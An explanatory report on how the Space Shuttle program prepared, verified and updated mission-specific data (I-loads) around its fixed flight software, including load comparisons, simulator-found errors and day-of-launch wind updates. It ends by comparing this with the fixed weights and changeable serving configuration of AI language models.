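# Mission-specific data as a hazard in Shuttle and launch-vehicle software, and what it implies for AI models with fixed weights

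## Fixed programs and the data that change around them

Mission-specific data are the numbers that engineers load into the computers of a spacecraft or launch vehicle for one flight, such as the mass of the payload, the planned path of the ascent, the expected winds and the constants that tune the steering. These numbers change with every flight, but the program that reads them mostly stays the same. Engineers test the program at length before releasing it, and after that they allow changes only through formal approval.

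One wrong data value can make a flight fail even if the program passed all its tests and nobody has changed it since. On April 30, 1999, a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar military communications satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered one filter constant incorrectly. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a study of five accidents, Leveson reports that the Titan program office considered the software "mature, stable" and preferred to spend its limited resources on hardware. In most of the accidents she studied, the components worked as specified.

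AI language models have a similar split. Training produces a large set of numbers that then stays fixed, but the company running the model can change its instructions, settings and permissions within minutes.

### Why engineers keep the numbers out of the program

Take a simplified steering program that has to raise a spacecraft's speed by a given amount. If the engine pushes with a constant force F, the spacecraft has mass m, and we ignore the propellant it burns along the way, the engine has to run for

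t = m × Δv / F

where Δv is the gain in speed. For a spacecraft of 20,000 kg, a force of 30,000 newtons and a gain of 90 metres per second, the program calculates 60 seconds. Add 5,000 kg of payload and it calculates 75 seconds.

The formula is part of the program, and the mass is data. Engineers could write the figure 20,000 into the program, but then they would have to edit, rebuild and retest it for every new payload. Storing the mass separately in memory lets one tested program serve every mission, but it also creates a new way to fail. If someone enters 2,000 kg, the program calculates a burn of 6 seconds, which is correct for that mass, and the spacecraft gains 9 metres per second instead of the 90 it needed. Further tests of the formula would not reveal the error, because the formula is correct. A real vehicle measures its own motion and can correct for some errors of this kind, but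 it processes those measurements using constants that somebody has also loaded.

NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011 with many different payloads, depended heavily on this separation. In *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, Spector and Gifford (1984) interviewed the IBM managers responsible for the Shuttle's main flight program. Jack Clemons, who ran development and verification, said his team had designed the software to take lift-off weight and atmospheric conditions as constants, so that a postponed launch or a changed payload did not require new code.

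New Shuttle code took a long time to test and release. For the first flight, about 50 people spent some two years testing guidance, navigation and control alone, and built about 1,000 test cases, each of which typically took one person two weeks. On later flights IBM concentrated its tests on whatever had changed, but a new requirement still took an average of two years to reach the field, according to Tomayko's *Computers in Spaceflight* (1988), a history of NASA's onboard computing.

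Changing code also exposes the software to compiler bugs, because the code must be recompiled, whereas changing a payload mass requires no recompiling. In June 1983, days before the seventh Shuttle flight, an IBM employee found a bug in the latest release of the compiler. *Computers in Spaceflight* recounts that programmers had already modified and recompiled more than 200 flight modules with it, and IBM had to check them all before the launch could go ahead.

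Clemons told Spector and Gifford that, over time, his staff were verifying less code and more sets of constants. By the time of the interview, IBM could adjust 8,000 to 10,000 parameters, and it typically changed 800 to 1,000 sixteen-bit words for a flight. Better tools should have reduced the number of staff he needed, but the growing number of missions kept it from falling.

### The Shuttle's flight software in outline

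The Shuttle flew with two essentially independent programs, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The larger was IBM's Primary Avionics Software System, or PASS, which steered the vehicle, tracked its position, monitored its systems and payloads, and checked out its equipment. When an astronaut moved a hand controller, the computers read the movement and issued the commands, and most subsystems had no manual backup. During ascent and entry, four of the orbiter's five computers ran identical copies of PASS in step, so that the vehicle could survive a computer failure. PASS was too big for a computer's memory, so IBM divided it into eight parts, and the computers loaded the part they needed from tape at quiet moments before launch or in orbit.

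Because four copies of one program all contain the same mistakes, NASA had Rockwell International write the Backup Flight System (BFS) separately, from a subset of the same requirements. The BFS ran in the fifth computer and fit entirely in its memory. It covered only what the crew would need to complete an ascent or entry safely, keep control of the vehicle in orbit, and monitor its systems during ascent and entry. During ascent and entry, the BFS received the same sensor data as PASS and computed its own commands, which had no effect unless an astronaut pressed a switch to engage it. At the time of the IBM interview, no crew had needed to engage the BFS on a mission.

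NASA called each major new version of the two programs an operational increment. One came out about once a year, but each took up to 28 months, so several were in progress at once. The NASA procedure of November 1991, which the National Research Council reprinted, allots about 3 months to defining the changes, 16 to writing and testing them, and 9 to preparing the first mission to use them. These add up to 28 months, so the 28-month maximum probably includes preparing the first mission.

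IBM and Rockwell then handed the release to the Space Transportation System Operations Contractor, a Rockwell division separate from the group that wrote the BFS. The contractor added payload data, initialization data, formats for the telemetry that the vehicle radioed to the ground, and patches (small, late corrections to the program).

The released program is a *frozen baseline*, meaning that people may change it only through formal approval. Despite this restriction, more than half of the PASS modules changed over the first twelve flights because NASA kept asking for new capabilities. *Reconfiguration* fits the baseline to one mission by adding data and approved patches. The result is the *flight load*, the complete memory image that the vehicle carries.

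An *I-load* (initialization load) is a value set for a particular mission or vehicle and read by the unchanged program. Orr (2015), who verified parts of PASS before the first flight, describes I-loads in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* as the means of fitting generic software to a specific mission. The National Research Council's examples include ascent and descent profiles, winds, payload mass and the peculiarities of the individual orbiter. It calls I-loads "not strictly a part of the flight software", while granting that the software would not run properly without them. Its committee assessed how NASA developed and checked flight software but did not consider how I-loads were determined, controlled or tested. NASA had audits and comparisons for that purpose, but a software review could leave these out because the committee treated I-loads as separate from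 the software.

The I-loads also limit how well the backup program can protect against errors. Under the 1991 procedure, one NASA organisation defined the mission data for both PASS and the BFS. Two independent programming teams are unlikely to make all the same coding mistakes, but their independence would not help if that organisation supplied a wrong figure to both programs.

### Four kinds of error

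Return to the invented steering program, and suppose that the payload really weighs 20,000 kg. Four different things can go wrong.

- Value error: the number that people approved is itself wrong. An analyst forgets the bracket that holds the payload, and the review board approves 19,000 kg.
- Transfer error: people chose the right number, but someone typed, copied or loaded a different one. The board approves 20,000 kg and a technician types 2,000.
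- Applicability error: the number is right for another mission, vehicle or model, but not for this one. An engineer carries over 15,000 kg from the previous flight, whose payload did weigh that much.
- Out-of-range use: people use a fixed program under mission conditions outside those for which they verified it. The load contains the correct 20,000 kg, but the engineers tested the program only up to 18,000.

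The categories overlap a little, since a board that approves last flight's mass for this flight has also approved a wrong value. Separate names are still useful because the errors need different checks. Comparing the loaded number with the approved one will catch the technician's 2,000 but not the 19,000, which matches the paperwork. To catch the 19,000, somebody has to repeat the calculation or weigh the payload. To catch the 15,000, somebody has to ask which flight the figure came from. In the last case the number is correct, and a check will help only if the engineers recorded the limits of their tests and someone compares the mission with those limits.

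The Titan constant of 1999 was a transfer error, and in principle the easiest of the four to find.

### What stays fixed in an AI model, and what does not

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very long calculation. Its *weights* are the numbers in that calculation, often billions of them, which the developer sets by training the model on examples. The weights are numbers and so look like data, but they correspond to the Shuttle's program because they stay fixed between model releases while other things change around them.

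The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a score for every token that could come next. Software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The model's input usually begins with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the developer or from the operator (a business that builds a product on the model). The user's text comes after it. A bank might use a system prompt to restrict the model to questions about accounts.

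*Sampling settings* govern how the software draws the next token. The best known is the temperature, T. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Take three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5 the first rises to about 87 percent and the third falls below 2. Another setting, top-k, keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k set to 2 and the temperature at 1, the third candidate disappears and the others share its portion, giving 73 and 27 percent. The weights and the scores are the same in all these cases, but the resulting text can differ.

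Many models can also use *tools*, which are programs that the surrounding software runs when the model's output contains a request in the right format. A tool may search the web, execute code or send an email. *Access rights* determine which files, accounts and networks the tools can reach. If the model outputs a request to delete a file, the request is harmless text unless the access rights allow the deletion.

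These, routing (which server or model variant handles a request), and safeguards such as filters on harmful output make up the *serving configuration*, which is everything outside the weights that shapes how a deployed model behaves.

| Part | What it takes to change it | Does the model keep its name? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training and a new release, typically weeks or months | Usually not |
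| System prompt | Editing a text, minutes | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Changing a number, minutes or less | Yes |
| Tools and access rights | Editing a list or a permission, minutes if the tool already exists | Yes |
| Routing and safeguards | Switching a setting, minutes, though a new filter takes longer to build | Yes |

A model's name therefore specifies much less than a Shuttle flight load did, because a flight load contained the program, the mission data and the patches together. Two people who use the same named model a day apart may be using different prompts, settings and tools without knowing it.

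For the Shuttle and for AI models alike, the practical question is when it is safe to verify the changing part apart from the fixed part. IBM had an answer for one simple case. The Shuttle's flight control algorithms for ascent were polynomials, of the general form

u = c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x² + … + c_n xⁿ

in which the coefficients c_0 to c_n were values that could change with each flight. Tony Macina, IBM's manager of flight operations for the onboard software, told Spector and Gifford that his team could try a variety of coefficients during testing and satisfy itself that the polynomials met the requirements. After that, IBM could change the coefficients from flight to flight with very little extra testing. The argument works because the program uses each coefficient in one known way, so a test with some values is good evidence about others.

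For every flight, IBM also simulated the ascent, aborts, entry and other phases of the mission with the reconfigured software, and NASA ran further tests afterwards. Macina explained that many changes arrived together, and he wanted to be sure that the combination could fly the vehicle.

A model processes its system prompt in the same calculation as the rest of the text, and the prompt can influence every token that follows. Nobody can write a short formula for its effect. A test of one prompt is therefore weaker evidence about the next prompt than a test of one set of coefficients was about the next set.

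## How the Shuttle program built and checked the data for each flight

Engineers submitted about 10,050 I-loads to fit the Shuttle's flight software to a single mission. Picka and Glenn give this count in *Space Shuttle Ascent Flight Design Process*, a review they presented a few months after the last Shuttle launch in 2011. The team that designed the ascent was responsible for about 1,650 of these values, or 16 percent, including many that had to be new for each mission.

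For a normal flight, some ascent I-loads specified how the vehicle should pitch and turn during the first stage, when the main engines should throttle down, and what speed and angle the vehicle should have reached when the engines shut off. Others were used only after an engine failure, such as the timing of propellant dumps before an emergency landing. Still others controlled the cockpit displays.

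Both PASS and the BFS needed new data for every flight. Mangieri, Garman and Vice (2012) write in *Spacecraft Avionics Software development then and now* that the trajectory figures for military payloads were often classified, which made work much harder for the facility that built the loads.

Judging by IBM's figures from the early 1980s, many values probably stayed the same from one flight to the next, so engineers had to check the new values and make sure the old ones still suited the mission.

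The 1991 NASA procedure in the National Research Council report describes how the agency and its contractors turned approved numbers into a flight load. The table combines that procedure with the design schedule in Picka and Glenn. The schedule dates from late in the program, so the rows do not describe any one mission.

| Days before launch | Step | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 288 to 233 | Designers calculate the ascent values and try them in simulated trajectories | Value errors with a visible effect |
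| 233 to 210 | Engineers check the submitted values and a board approves them | Value and applicability errors |
| 161 | Contractors build an early load for the mission | Transfer errors |
| 77 | Contractors build the final load twice and compare the results, and owners audit their values again | Transfer errors |
| After the final build | Engineers run simulated flights with the final load | Value errors with a visible effect, out-of-range use |
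| About 21, about 14, and 2 | Managers hold readiness reviews | Problems that somebody has already noticed |
| 5 | Contractors read back the orbiter's tapes and compare them bit by bit | Transfer errors, unapproved changes |

### Choosing the numbers

The ascent designers had about seven weeks to set their data values. The order of the work mattered because many values depended on others. A panel first set the ground rules and constraints for the mission. The designers then worked out the I-loads for a normal ascent, then those for aborts that would bring the orbiter back intact. After that, they checked the more desperate aborts in a few representative cases and set the display values.

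The designers varied the guidance targets, the landing site, when an engine failed, and whether engines failed together or one after another. For each set of values, automated tools compared the simulated trajectories with the limits NASA had certified for the vehicle. Picka and Glenn recommend running the full range of cases for the fast-changing phases of flight if there is enough computing power, because this can expose gaps in the verification early. They advise against relying on a few cases that seem representative.

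Every I-load had an owner responsible for its value. Under the 1991 procedure, owners audited their I-loads before NASA's software control board approved them, and again after the contractors had built the final load. An owner who knows where a number came from can catch a value error or an applicability error before approval. In the second audit, the owner can also catch a mismatch between the final load and the approved number.

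A mistake in 2009 shows how a wrong value could pass the ordinary checks. *Non-Optimal SSME Trim OMS Mass I-Load Selection* (2009), an internal anomaly report, concerns an I-load for STS-130 that gave the mass of the orbital maneuvering system (OMS). The OMS engines could also fire during ascent to assist the main engines. The autopilot used the OMS mass to track the vehicle's center of gravity and trim the direction of the main engines' thrust.

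The designers submitted 707.40 slugs (a slug is about 14.6 kg) without subtracting the propellant that the OMS engines would burn during the ascent. The correct figure was 587.06 slugs, so theirs was about 1,760 kg, or 20 percent, too high.

The error began with a calculation tool that took its propellant figures automatically from a data file. An engineer ran the tool the day before the file arrived, and it produced a plausible number without a warning. The next day the engineer followed the standard procedure and entered the length of the burn into the trajectory simulation by hand. The simulation therefore used the right burn, and its valid-looking trajectory helped hide the mistake in the I-load. When a second propellant file arrived, the engineer confirmed that it matched the first and saw no reason to run the tool again.

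The trajectories passed the standard checks. The procedures also described how to calculate the value manually, but this step was optional, and nobody did it because the calculation was complicated and the tool could do it.

Boeing engineers questioned the figure in an independent assessment between submission and approval. The designers recalculated it, and their result agreed well with Boeing's. The board approved the corrected value on schedule in May 2009.

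The designers judged that the original number would have been acceptable to fly, since the trajectories had stayed within limits. The case shows that a trajectory check can find a flight acceptable even when a number is wrong, but it doesn't show how well the program caught dangerous values. If Boeing had missed the error, both contractors would have built 707.40 into their loads, so the loads would have matched.

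Afterwards the designers changed the tool to warn the user about a missing propellant file. They also decided to run it twice, once after each file arrived, and to write the key inputs into a checklist.

Picka and Glenn do not discuss STS-130, but they draw lessons from similar cases. They want constraints checked as early in the process as possible, in as few separate systems as is practical, and the checks tested over the whole operating range. Much of the reason is that errors found later take more work to fix. The STS-130 designers only had to submit a new number, but an error found after the build could require an I-load patch, with a new build and new tests. Picka and Glenn also warn against tools that do everything at the press of a button, and prefer checkpoints where an engineer can step in.

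Picka and Glenn advise avoiding *derived I-loads*, which engineers calculate from other I-loads before sending them to the flight software. Suppose, in the invented steering program, that engineers load the payload mass and a burn time calculated from it. The onboard program is shorter because it doesn't have to calculate the burn time. But when the mass changes from 20,000 to 25,000 kg, somebody has to remember to change the time from 60 to 75 seconds, and somebody else has to check that the two agree. Picka and Glenn report that derived I-loads on the Shuttle at first reduced the amount of onboard code, but then required more verification work in the form of extra audits and patch checks.

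### Building the load twice

Once the board had approved the values, the operations contractor ran them through reconfiguration tools and combined them with the released programs. An IBM group separate from the PASS developers independently did the same for PASS. Rockwell's group in Downey, California, which had written the BFS, built a second version of the backup load. The operations contractor then merged PASS, the BFS and the software for the main engine controllers into one load for the orbiter's tapes. IBM also assembled this combined load independently, compared the two versions, and reported any unexpected difference to a control board.

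Contractors built an early load for each mission 161 days before launch and the final one at 77 days, and they could make partial updates and corrections along the way. They also prepared several missions in parallel from the same released program, so engineers could mix up similar sets of data for different flights.

A bit comparison checks the stored ones and zeros. A mass of 20,000, written as a sixteen-bit whole number, is 0100111000100000, and 2,000 is 0000011111010000. They differ in seven places, so a comparison would flag the word.

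The benefit of a second build is large when the mistakes are independent. Suppose that a contractor corrupts any given value once in 10,000 times. With 10,050 values, a single build would contain about one corrupted value per flight on average. The chance that two contractors both corrupt the same value is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

which for 10,050 values comes to about one case in 10,000 flights. Even then the comparison would miss it only if both contractors arrived at the same wrong number. These rates are invented, but the logic holds for any small rate, provided the mistakes really are independent.

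The two builders' mistakes were not always independent. Both started from the same approved values, so an error in those values would reach both loads. They also shared some tools, and a fault in one of these could have produced the same wrong bits in both loads. Under the 1991 procedure, IBM and Rockwell maintained all the tools that could affect the load, and the operations contractor received its build tools under the control of the software board. For the payload-related data, each contractor checked the source inputs, the syntax and the consistency of its products before the comparison. These checks could find a garbled or contradictory input but not a wrong number that looked reasonable.

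A comparison cannot find applicability errors either. Picka and Glenn therefore ask for proof that the data are correct, reached their destination intact, and apply to the mission at hand. Their own team had reason to care about applicability because it started each design from existing I-load values to save time. They recommend explicit criteria for selecting any large set of data that stays the same or follows repeatable features of a mission.

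### Flying the mission on the ground

Once the final load was built, engineers could test the program and the mission's data together. NASA called this *Level 8* testing; the lower levels covered the program's development. The operations contractor and IBM each ran a set of simulated flights, with similar but not identical test cases. The software control board approved the test requirements.

The test computers were equivalent to those in the orbiter, and a mainframe supplied them with simulated motion, sensor readings and mission conditions. Mangieri and colleagues describe the device that connected the two, which could stop and restart the flight computers so that the mainframe could keep up and engineers could extract data from inside the running program. The simulated flights therefore did not run in real time, and engineers had to script everything the crew would do.

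*Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems In-Flight Software Testing*, by DeMasie and Muratore, who worked in the NASA division that managed reconfiguration, reports that testing each flight's software took more than 40 people and followed a 77-day schedule. The software then contained over 6,000 mission-specific parameters. Engineers analyzed the simulation results by measuring slopes and limits on stacks of paper plots with a pencil and a straight-edge. Most tests revealed few anomalies, and DeMasie and Muratore compare the job to an airline pilot's, "99 percent boredom and 1 percent terror". Staff turnover was extremely high.

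NASA then introduced a program that compared the plots with the written test criteria and listed every value or slope outside its limits. DeMasie and Muratore expected the schedule to shorten soon from 77 days to 56. This automation reduces tedium, but it detects only violations of criteria that somebody has already written down, and the wrong OMS mass in 2009 violated none of them.

Simulated flights can find value errors that nobody noticed on paper, but only if the simulator has the correct facts. Take the steering program again, with 2,000 kg loaded instead of 20,000. The program orders a 6-second burn. If the simulator models a spacecraft of 20,000 kg, the speed rises by 9 meters per second instead of 90 and the test fails. If somebody copied 2,000 kg into the simulator as well, the simulated spacecraft gains

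30,000 N × 6 s / 2,000 kg = 90 m/s

and the test passes. This could matter for the Shuttle, because reconfiguration also supplied the simulators with initial conditions and model data. The operations contractor and IBM received identical test conditions, and IBM compared its simulator build with the operations contractor's. The comparison made their results easier to check against each other, but it could not reveal an error in the conditions that both had received.

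Other laboratories partly made up for this. Engineers at the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory ran the load with vehicle hardware in real time and compared the results with predictions from separate simulations. For ascent and descent, they ran PASS and the BFS under identical conditions and checked whether the two agreed at key points. Astronauts and flight controllers also flew the entire mission in the Shuttle Mission Simulator as part of their training. Under the 1991 procedure, this simulator was not a formal verification tool, but NASA reviewed problems found there to see whether they affected the flight load.

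Tests in the mission simulator revealed three problems involving mission data that Orr lists among the software errors that could have killed a crew. By his account, none of the three was present on a flight.

In October 1982 a crew was practicing an abort in preparation for the fifth flight. The program was dumping propellant through 20 of the small steering jets, and it should have stopped once the normal acceleration (at right angles to the vehicle's length) exceeded 0.05 g. It carried on because the I-load contained 1.61. One g is 32.2 feet per second squared, so

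0.05 × 32.2 = 1.61

The requirements gave the limit in feet and seconds, the program used multiples of g, and nobody had converted the number. The error would have left the jets without fuel to control the vehicle, and switching to the BFS would not have helped. Programmers had just changed this limit from a fixed constant to an I-load, and they inspected the code but released it without testing. The new value was 32 times too high, so a simple range check at submission might have caught it, as Picka and Glenn's advice about early checks suggests.

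The March 1983 problem arose in the transfer of data from PASS to the BFS, while engineers were setting up the simulator for training on the eighth flight. PASS received late steering figures to allow for the winds on launch day and passed them to the BFS, but it sent four of them in a different order from the one the BFS expected. PASS would have flown correctly, but the BFS would have steered wrongly if the crew had engaged it during ascent. This was a transfer error caused by a mistake in the code. IBM had not tested the connection from the receiving side, and the fault appeared at once when engineers ran both programs together.

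The March 1987 case is the most difficult for anyone who wants to verify the program and its data separately. Since the fifth flight, PASS had contained a coding error in its guidance for an abort to a landing site across the Atlantic. The faulty code never ran with the I-load values used on earlier missions. The first load for STS-28 had new values that caused it to run, and the guidance failed during crew training. Orr does not suggest that the new values were wrong, so owners' audits and bit comparisons would have found nothing wrong with them. In this report's terms, it was an out-of-range use, because the new data put the program in a condition that its earlier tests had not covered. Engineers needed a simulated flight with that mission's own I-loads to find the error.

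Three cases are too few to show how often each check succeeded, and Orr chose them for their severity. But they suggest that crews found problems that inspections and scripted tests had missed.

### Readiness reviews and the final comparison

About three weeks before launch, NASA reviewed the results of both sets of Level 8 tests and every open software issue. It reviewed the whole flight a week later and again two days before launch. Each organization that had prepared software had to certify that its work was complete and that it knew of no problem that threatened the crew or the mission. These reviews made people responsible for disclosing problems and gave managers a chance to stop the launch, but they could not reveal a wrong number that nobody had noticed.

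Five days before launch, the contractors read back the contents of the magnetic tapes aboard the orbiter. The operations contractor compared them with its own load, and IBM compared them with the load it had built independently. NASA would not authorize the flight until the contractors had explained every difference.

Engineers allowed for differences because the board might have approved a correction since the final build. An approved correction should change certain data words in a known way, so engineers could match each changed bit with its paperwork. A change without paperwork meant that somebody had altered the load without approval or that the tape had a copying error.

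This comparison used the copy that the vehicle's computers would load their software from, so it could catch errors from any transfer since the build. It could not check values that engineers sent to the computers on launch day.

### What the error counts cover

The strongest statistics on the quality of Shuttle software come from the National Research Council's 1993 assessment, which defines a *severity 1* error as one that could cause the loss of the Shuttle or its crew, however unlikely the circumstances. According to the assessment, engineers had reported 16 such errors in released versions since 1981. Eight remained in code that flew, but none took effect in flight. Another 12 errors of lower severity occurred in PASS during flights. Three threatened the mission, and people found ways around the other nine.

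Orr's later tally is similar. He counts 17 severity 1 code errors, none of them found in flight, and calculates that crews were never exposed to 11 of them, because engineers had fixed them before flight or the faulty code was dormant.

These figures provide little information about I-loads, which the National Research Council committee left out of its review even though it listed mission-specific software and data among its subjects. The committee's counts cover released versions of the program, before the operations contractor added a mission's numbers, so an error in one flight's payload mass would not normally appear in them. Program errors and data errors are not perfectly separated, however, since Orr includes the 1.61 limit among the errors in PASS.

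The sources also disagree about whether the Shuttle flew with the fault that put the BFS's wind figures in the wrong order. The National Research Council writes that it did, but Orr lists no flight at risk from it. Orr's dates support his account, because he places the fault in a load for the eighth flight and its discovery in March 1983, before the seventh flight.

There is no comparable count for the data themselves. Picka and Glenn report that the flight designers' anomaly system documented hundreds of problems over the years, only a handful of them serious. But the system covered all kinds of mistakes in every flight design discipline, so these numbers do not give an error rate for the 10,050 I-loads.

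## Late changes to Shuttle data, up to launch day

Engineers approved a mission's I-loads about seven months before launch, but the mission kept changing after that. Payloads gained weight, launches slipped, and nobody could measure launch-day winds until launch day. Setting the numbers early gave engineers more time to test them and let the crew train with them, but numbers set later would fit the real flight better.

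A mismatch between expected and actual winds could stop a launch even when nothing was broken. In September 1988, the launch of Discovery, the first Shuttle flight since the Challenger accident, looked unlikely because the winds were too light. NASA had prepared for the stronger winds of autumn, but Florida still had summer conditions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Flight of the Shuttle Discovery*. Discovery eventually lifted off.

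Early approval also allowed less useful testing than the schedule suggests. According to Picka and Glenn, the ascent designers frequently had to reassess their work as the mission changed, and often had to submit new values, which limited the usefulness of months of testing on the old ones.

### Patching the load

For much of the program, changing an approved value usually required an *I-load patch*. The designers formally submitted the new value, and other engineers verified it independently. The software organization then built a new version of the mission's flight software, which engineers tested in the Software Production Facility and the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory.

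A launch that slipped into a new calendar year could require a patch because some guidance and navigation values depended on the date. A change of runway at an emergency landing site or a late increase in the payload's weight could also require one. Engineers also studied what would happen if NASA removed a payload that wasn't ready. For STS-91, they considered leaving behind the AMS, a particle detector, which would have lightened the payload by about 7,000 pounds (3,200 kg).

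A patch was slow and expensive, but the new numbers were built and tested with the program and the rest of the data. The number of unplanned patches to ascent values was approaching a peak in 2001, while NASA was assembling the International Space Station.

### A later schedule

Between 1998 and 2002, NASA reorganized its flight preparation so that designers could start later. Crews and flight controllers for station missions began training with standard I-loads, so the designers no longer had to finish the mission's own values before training started.

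| Milestone | Older schedule, days before launch | Station schedule, days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Panel sets the ground rules for the design | 288 | 178 |
| Designers submit the I-loads | 233 | 128 |
| Board approves them | 210 | 105 |
| Simulators are ready for training with the mission's own data | 126 | 28 |

The designers submitted their values 105 days later than before, by which time they knew more about the payload and the launch date. Faster computers and fewer handovers also cut the design period from seven weeks to no more than five.

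Crews lost 98 days of simulator training with the mission's own numbers, which mattered because crew training had exposed dangerous data problems. For example, a crew training on standard values would probably not have triggered the STS-28 guidance failure of 1987. Station missions resembled one another, so such surprises were less likely, but still possible.

### Overwriting values in memory

Engineers could avoid a patch if the orbiter's computers would accept a new value by radio or cable on the launch pad. This *uplink* overwrote an I-load in the already loaded program shortly before liftoff. At first the flight software allowed this for only a small subset of I-loads, and NASA extended the list in three releases.

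| Software release | Ascent values that engineers could uplink |
|---|---|
| Before OI-26 | First-stage steering angles, measured winds, throttle settings, targets for the orbital plane and the orbital insertion burn |
| OI-26 added | Length of OMS engine burns during the second stage, and values for similar burns in an abort to orbit |
| OI-28 added | Vehicle masses used by the guidance, throttle limits, and the control of propellant dumps in two kinds of abort |
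| OI-29 added | Speed and flight-path angle at main engine shutdown, and further guidance and sequencing values for aborts |

STS-110, which launched on April 8, 2002, was the first flight with the OI-29 software. OI-29 let engineers uplink a comprehensive set of the ascent values that were most sensitive to late changes, though far from all 10,050 I-loads. It also calculated how the Earth's orientation shifts over time, so a launch delay no longer required new numbers for this.

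The longer list made a late design cycle possible. Thirty days before launch, the designers began a two-week redesign of the uplinkable values, using the latest information about the mission. During the final two weeks, a separate systems integration organization verified the results, and managers reviewed them before certifying the flight. Engineers could collect changes as they arrived and handle them together in the redesign, instead of considering a patch for each one.

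This avoided a rebuild and the patch tests in two facilities, but it meant less testing of the new values with the real flight program. Picka and Glenn recommend that design and verification teams have simulations containing the actual flight software, because these can reveal intricate problems in how the software starts up and orders its actions. Such simulations would be especially useful for late values, which could trigger dormant code.

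Picka and Glenn report that some uplinked values, including landing-site data, were lost when the computers switched from the ascent software to the entry software. They advise future programs to retain such data across these transitions.

### Steering for the day's winds

The wind values had to be updated closest to launch. The Shuttle began repeatedly recalculating its steering to reach a target once the solid rocket boosters had separated. Until then, it followed preset steering commands and did not work out a new path when the wind pushed it aside. Those commands therefore had to suit the wind in the lower atmosphere, particularly near 35,000 feet (about 11 km), where the pressure of the oncoming air was highest.

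NASA's process for setting I-loads on launch day was called the Day-of-Launch I-Load Update, or DOLILU. Harrington's *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design Operations* describes it as it stood when the Shuttle retired in 2011. Weather crews released balloons about ten miles from the launch pads. Each balloon took about 65 minutes to climb to some 58,000 feet (18 km), and the crews recorded the wind every 100 feet.

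| Hours and minutes before launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 | Crews release a balloon to check out the whole process |
| 4:50 | They release the balloon for the steering design |
| 3:35 | They release a backup for the design |
| 2:20 | They release the balloon for the final check on the main structural loads |
| About 1:30 | Controllers uplink the new values |
| 1:08 | Crews release the balloon for the final check on the roll maneuver |
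| 0:30 | The responsible officer gives the final go or no-go |

A team at NASA's Johnson Space Center calculated the new values in two steps. It first smoothed the wind profile, removing small features that probably wouldn't last until launch, and used the result to calculate throttle settings and preliminary steering. It then ran a more detailed simulation with the unsmoothed wind and adjusted the steering. The team aimed to keep the air from striking the vehicle sideways and to hold the angle of attack near −4 degrees, which reduced the load on the wings.

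The process produced 85 values. Controllers added the other late I-loads, which the designers had delivered 15 days before launch, and sent everything to the orbiter in one package. They then read back the computer's memory and compared it with the intended values. The uplink and this check took about 30 minutes.

Controllers could uplink only one set of values per launch attempt, and the computers left the mode that accepted them about an hour before liftoff. The balloon released 2 hours 20 minutes before liftoff finished its climb about 1 hour 15 minutes before liftoff, when the new steering values were already on board. Data from that balloon could still stop the launch, but they came too late for engineers to improve the steering.

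### Who checked the values, and against what

A second team, at another site and under separate management, verified the trajectory with software that its own programmers had written. The team received the balloon data directly from the launch site. Boeing performed this independent check, according to *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design and Verification Operational Concepts* (Harrington, 2010). Boeing engineers had also questioned the wrong OMS mass for STS-130.

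The two teams wrote their software to the same requirements and used data from the same balloons, so an error in the requirements or the data could have misled both teams. A third group, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reduced the risk from bad balloon data by comparing each balloon's wind profile with other measurements, such as those from a ground radar. The independent team never received the memory readout used to check the uplink, so no second team verified that check.

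The launch had to satisfy 150 rules. Forty-two of them protected specific points on the vehicle's structure, such as the attachments between the orbiter and its external tank. For each point, engineers calculated

margin = limit − (predicted load + √(w² + s² + g²))

where w allows for changes in the wind after the measurement, s for variations in the vehicle's systems, and g for gusts. Suppose that the limit is 100, the predicted load is 80, and the allowances are 12, 9 and 8. The allowances combine to 17, which leaves a margin of 3, and the launch can go ahead. If a later balloon raises the predicted load to 84, the margin falls to −1 and the answer is no-go. (These numbers are invented.) The allowances combine to less than their sum of 29 because all three are unlikely to reach their worst values together.

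NASA had worked out the wind allowance in advance from 1,000 pairs of wind profiles, measured about 2 or 3.5 hours apart. For each pair, engineers designed a trajectory for the first wind and simulated flying it through the second. They set the allowance so that the vehicle would stay within its limit in 99 percent of cases despite the change in wind.

The Shuttle could not launch on that attempt if the structural margin was negative after the last balloon, if the two teams' margins differed by more than a set tolerance, or if the wind had changed too much since the design. Engineers also rejected any wind profile from which the weather crew had removed more than three consecutive data points, because filling a larger gap with estimates could make an unsafe launch look safe.

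Other rules checked the new steering and wind tables against the range of values engineers had used to certify the vehicle. Managers could approve exceptions to these rules if they had good reason to think the flight was safe. Exceptions to the rules on rotation rates, throttle limits and the safety of people on the ground needed higher-level approval.

The prepared limits did not cover every danger. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, engineers reconstructed its flight in detail and found that the load on a booster strut had almost exceeded its certified limit during the roll just after liftoff. Falling foam had caused the accident, not the strut, but NASA then added a launch-day limit for that maneuver.

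### Why such late changes were acceptable

Engineers had years to check the process that produced the day's values, which they had only hours to check. To certify the process, they ran the design and its checks on 150 measured wind profiles for each month of the year. In February, the month with the worst results, at least 90 percent of the cases passed. If NASA had kept steering by the month's average wind, only about 30 percent would have passed.

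NASA's *LDO Console Handbook* (2004), written for the officer who gave the go or no-go, also schedules two system checkouts as rehearsals, one about three weeks before launch and the other about two days before. In the second, the officer had to look for implausible trajectories as well as broken limits, and compare the results with the independent team's. The next day, the officer confirmed that a trial transfer of the data had worked.

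Tests on past winds were probably the most important of these precautions. Without them and the limits, two teams could have agreed on a trajectory that the vehicle couldn't survive. The tests worked because engineers changed a short, known list of values and could calculate how each new set would affect the vehicle. Rehearsals and a second team made it less likely that somebody would misuse a sound process.

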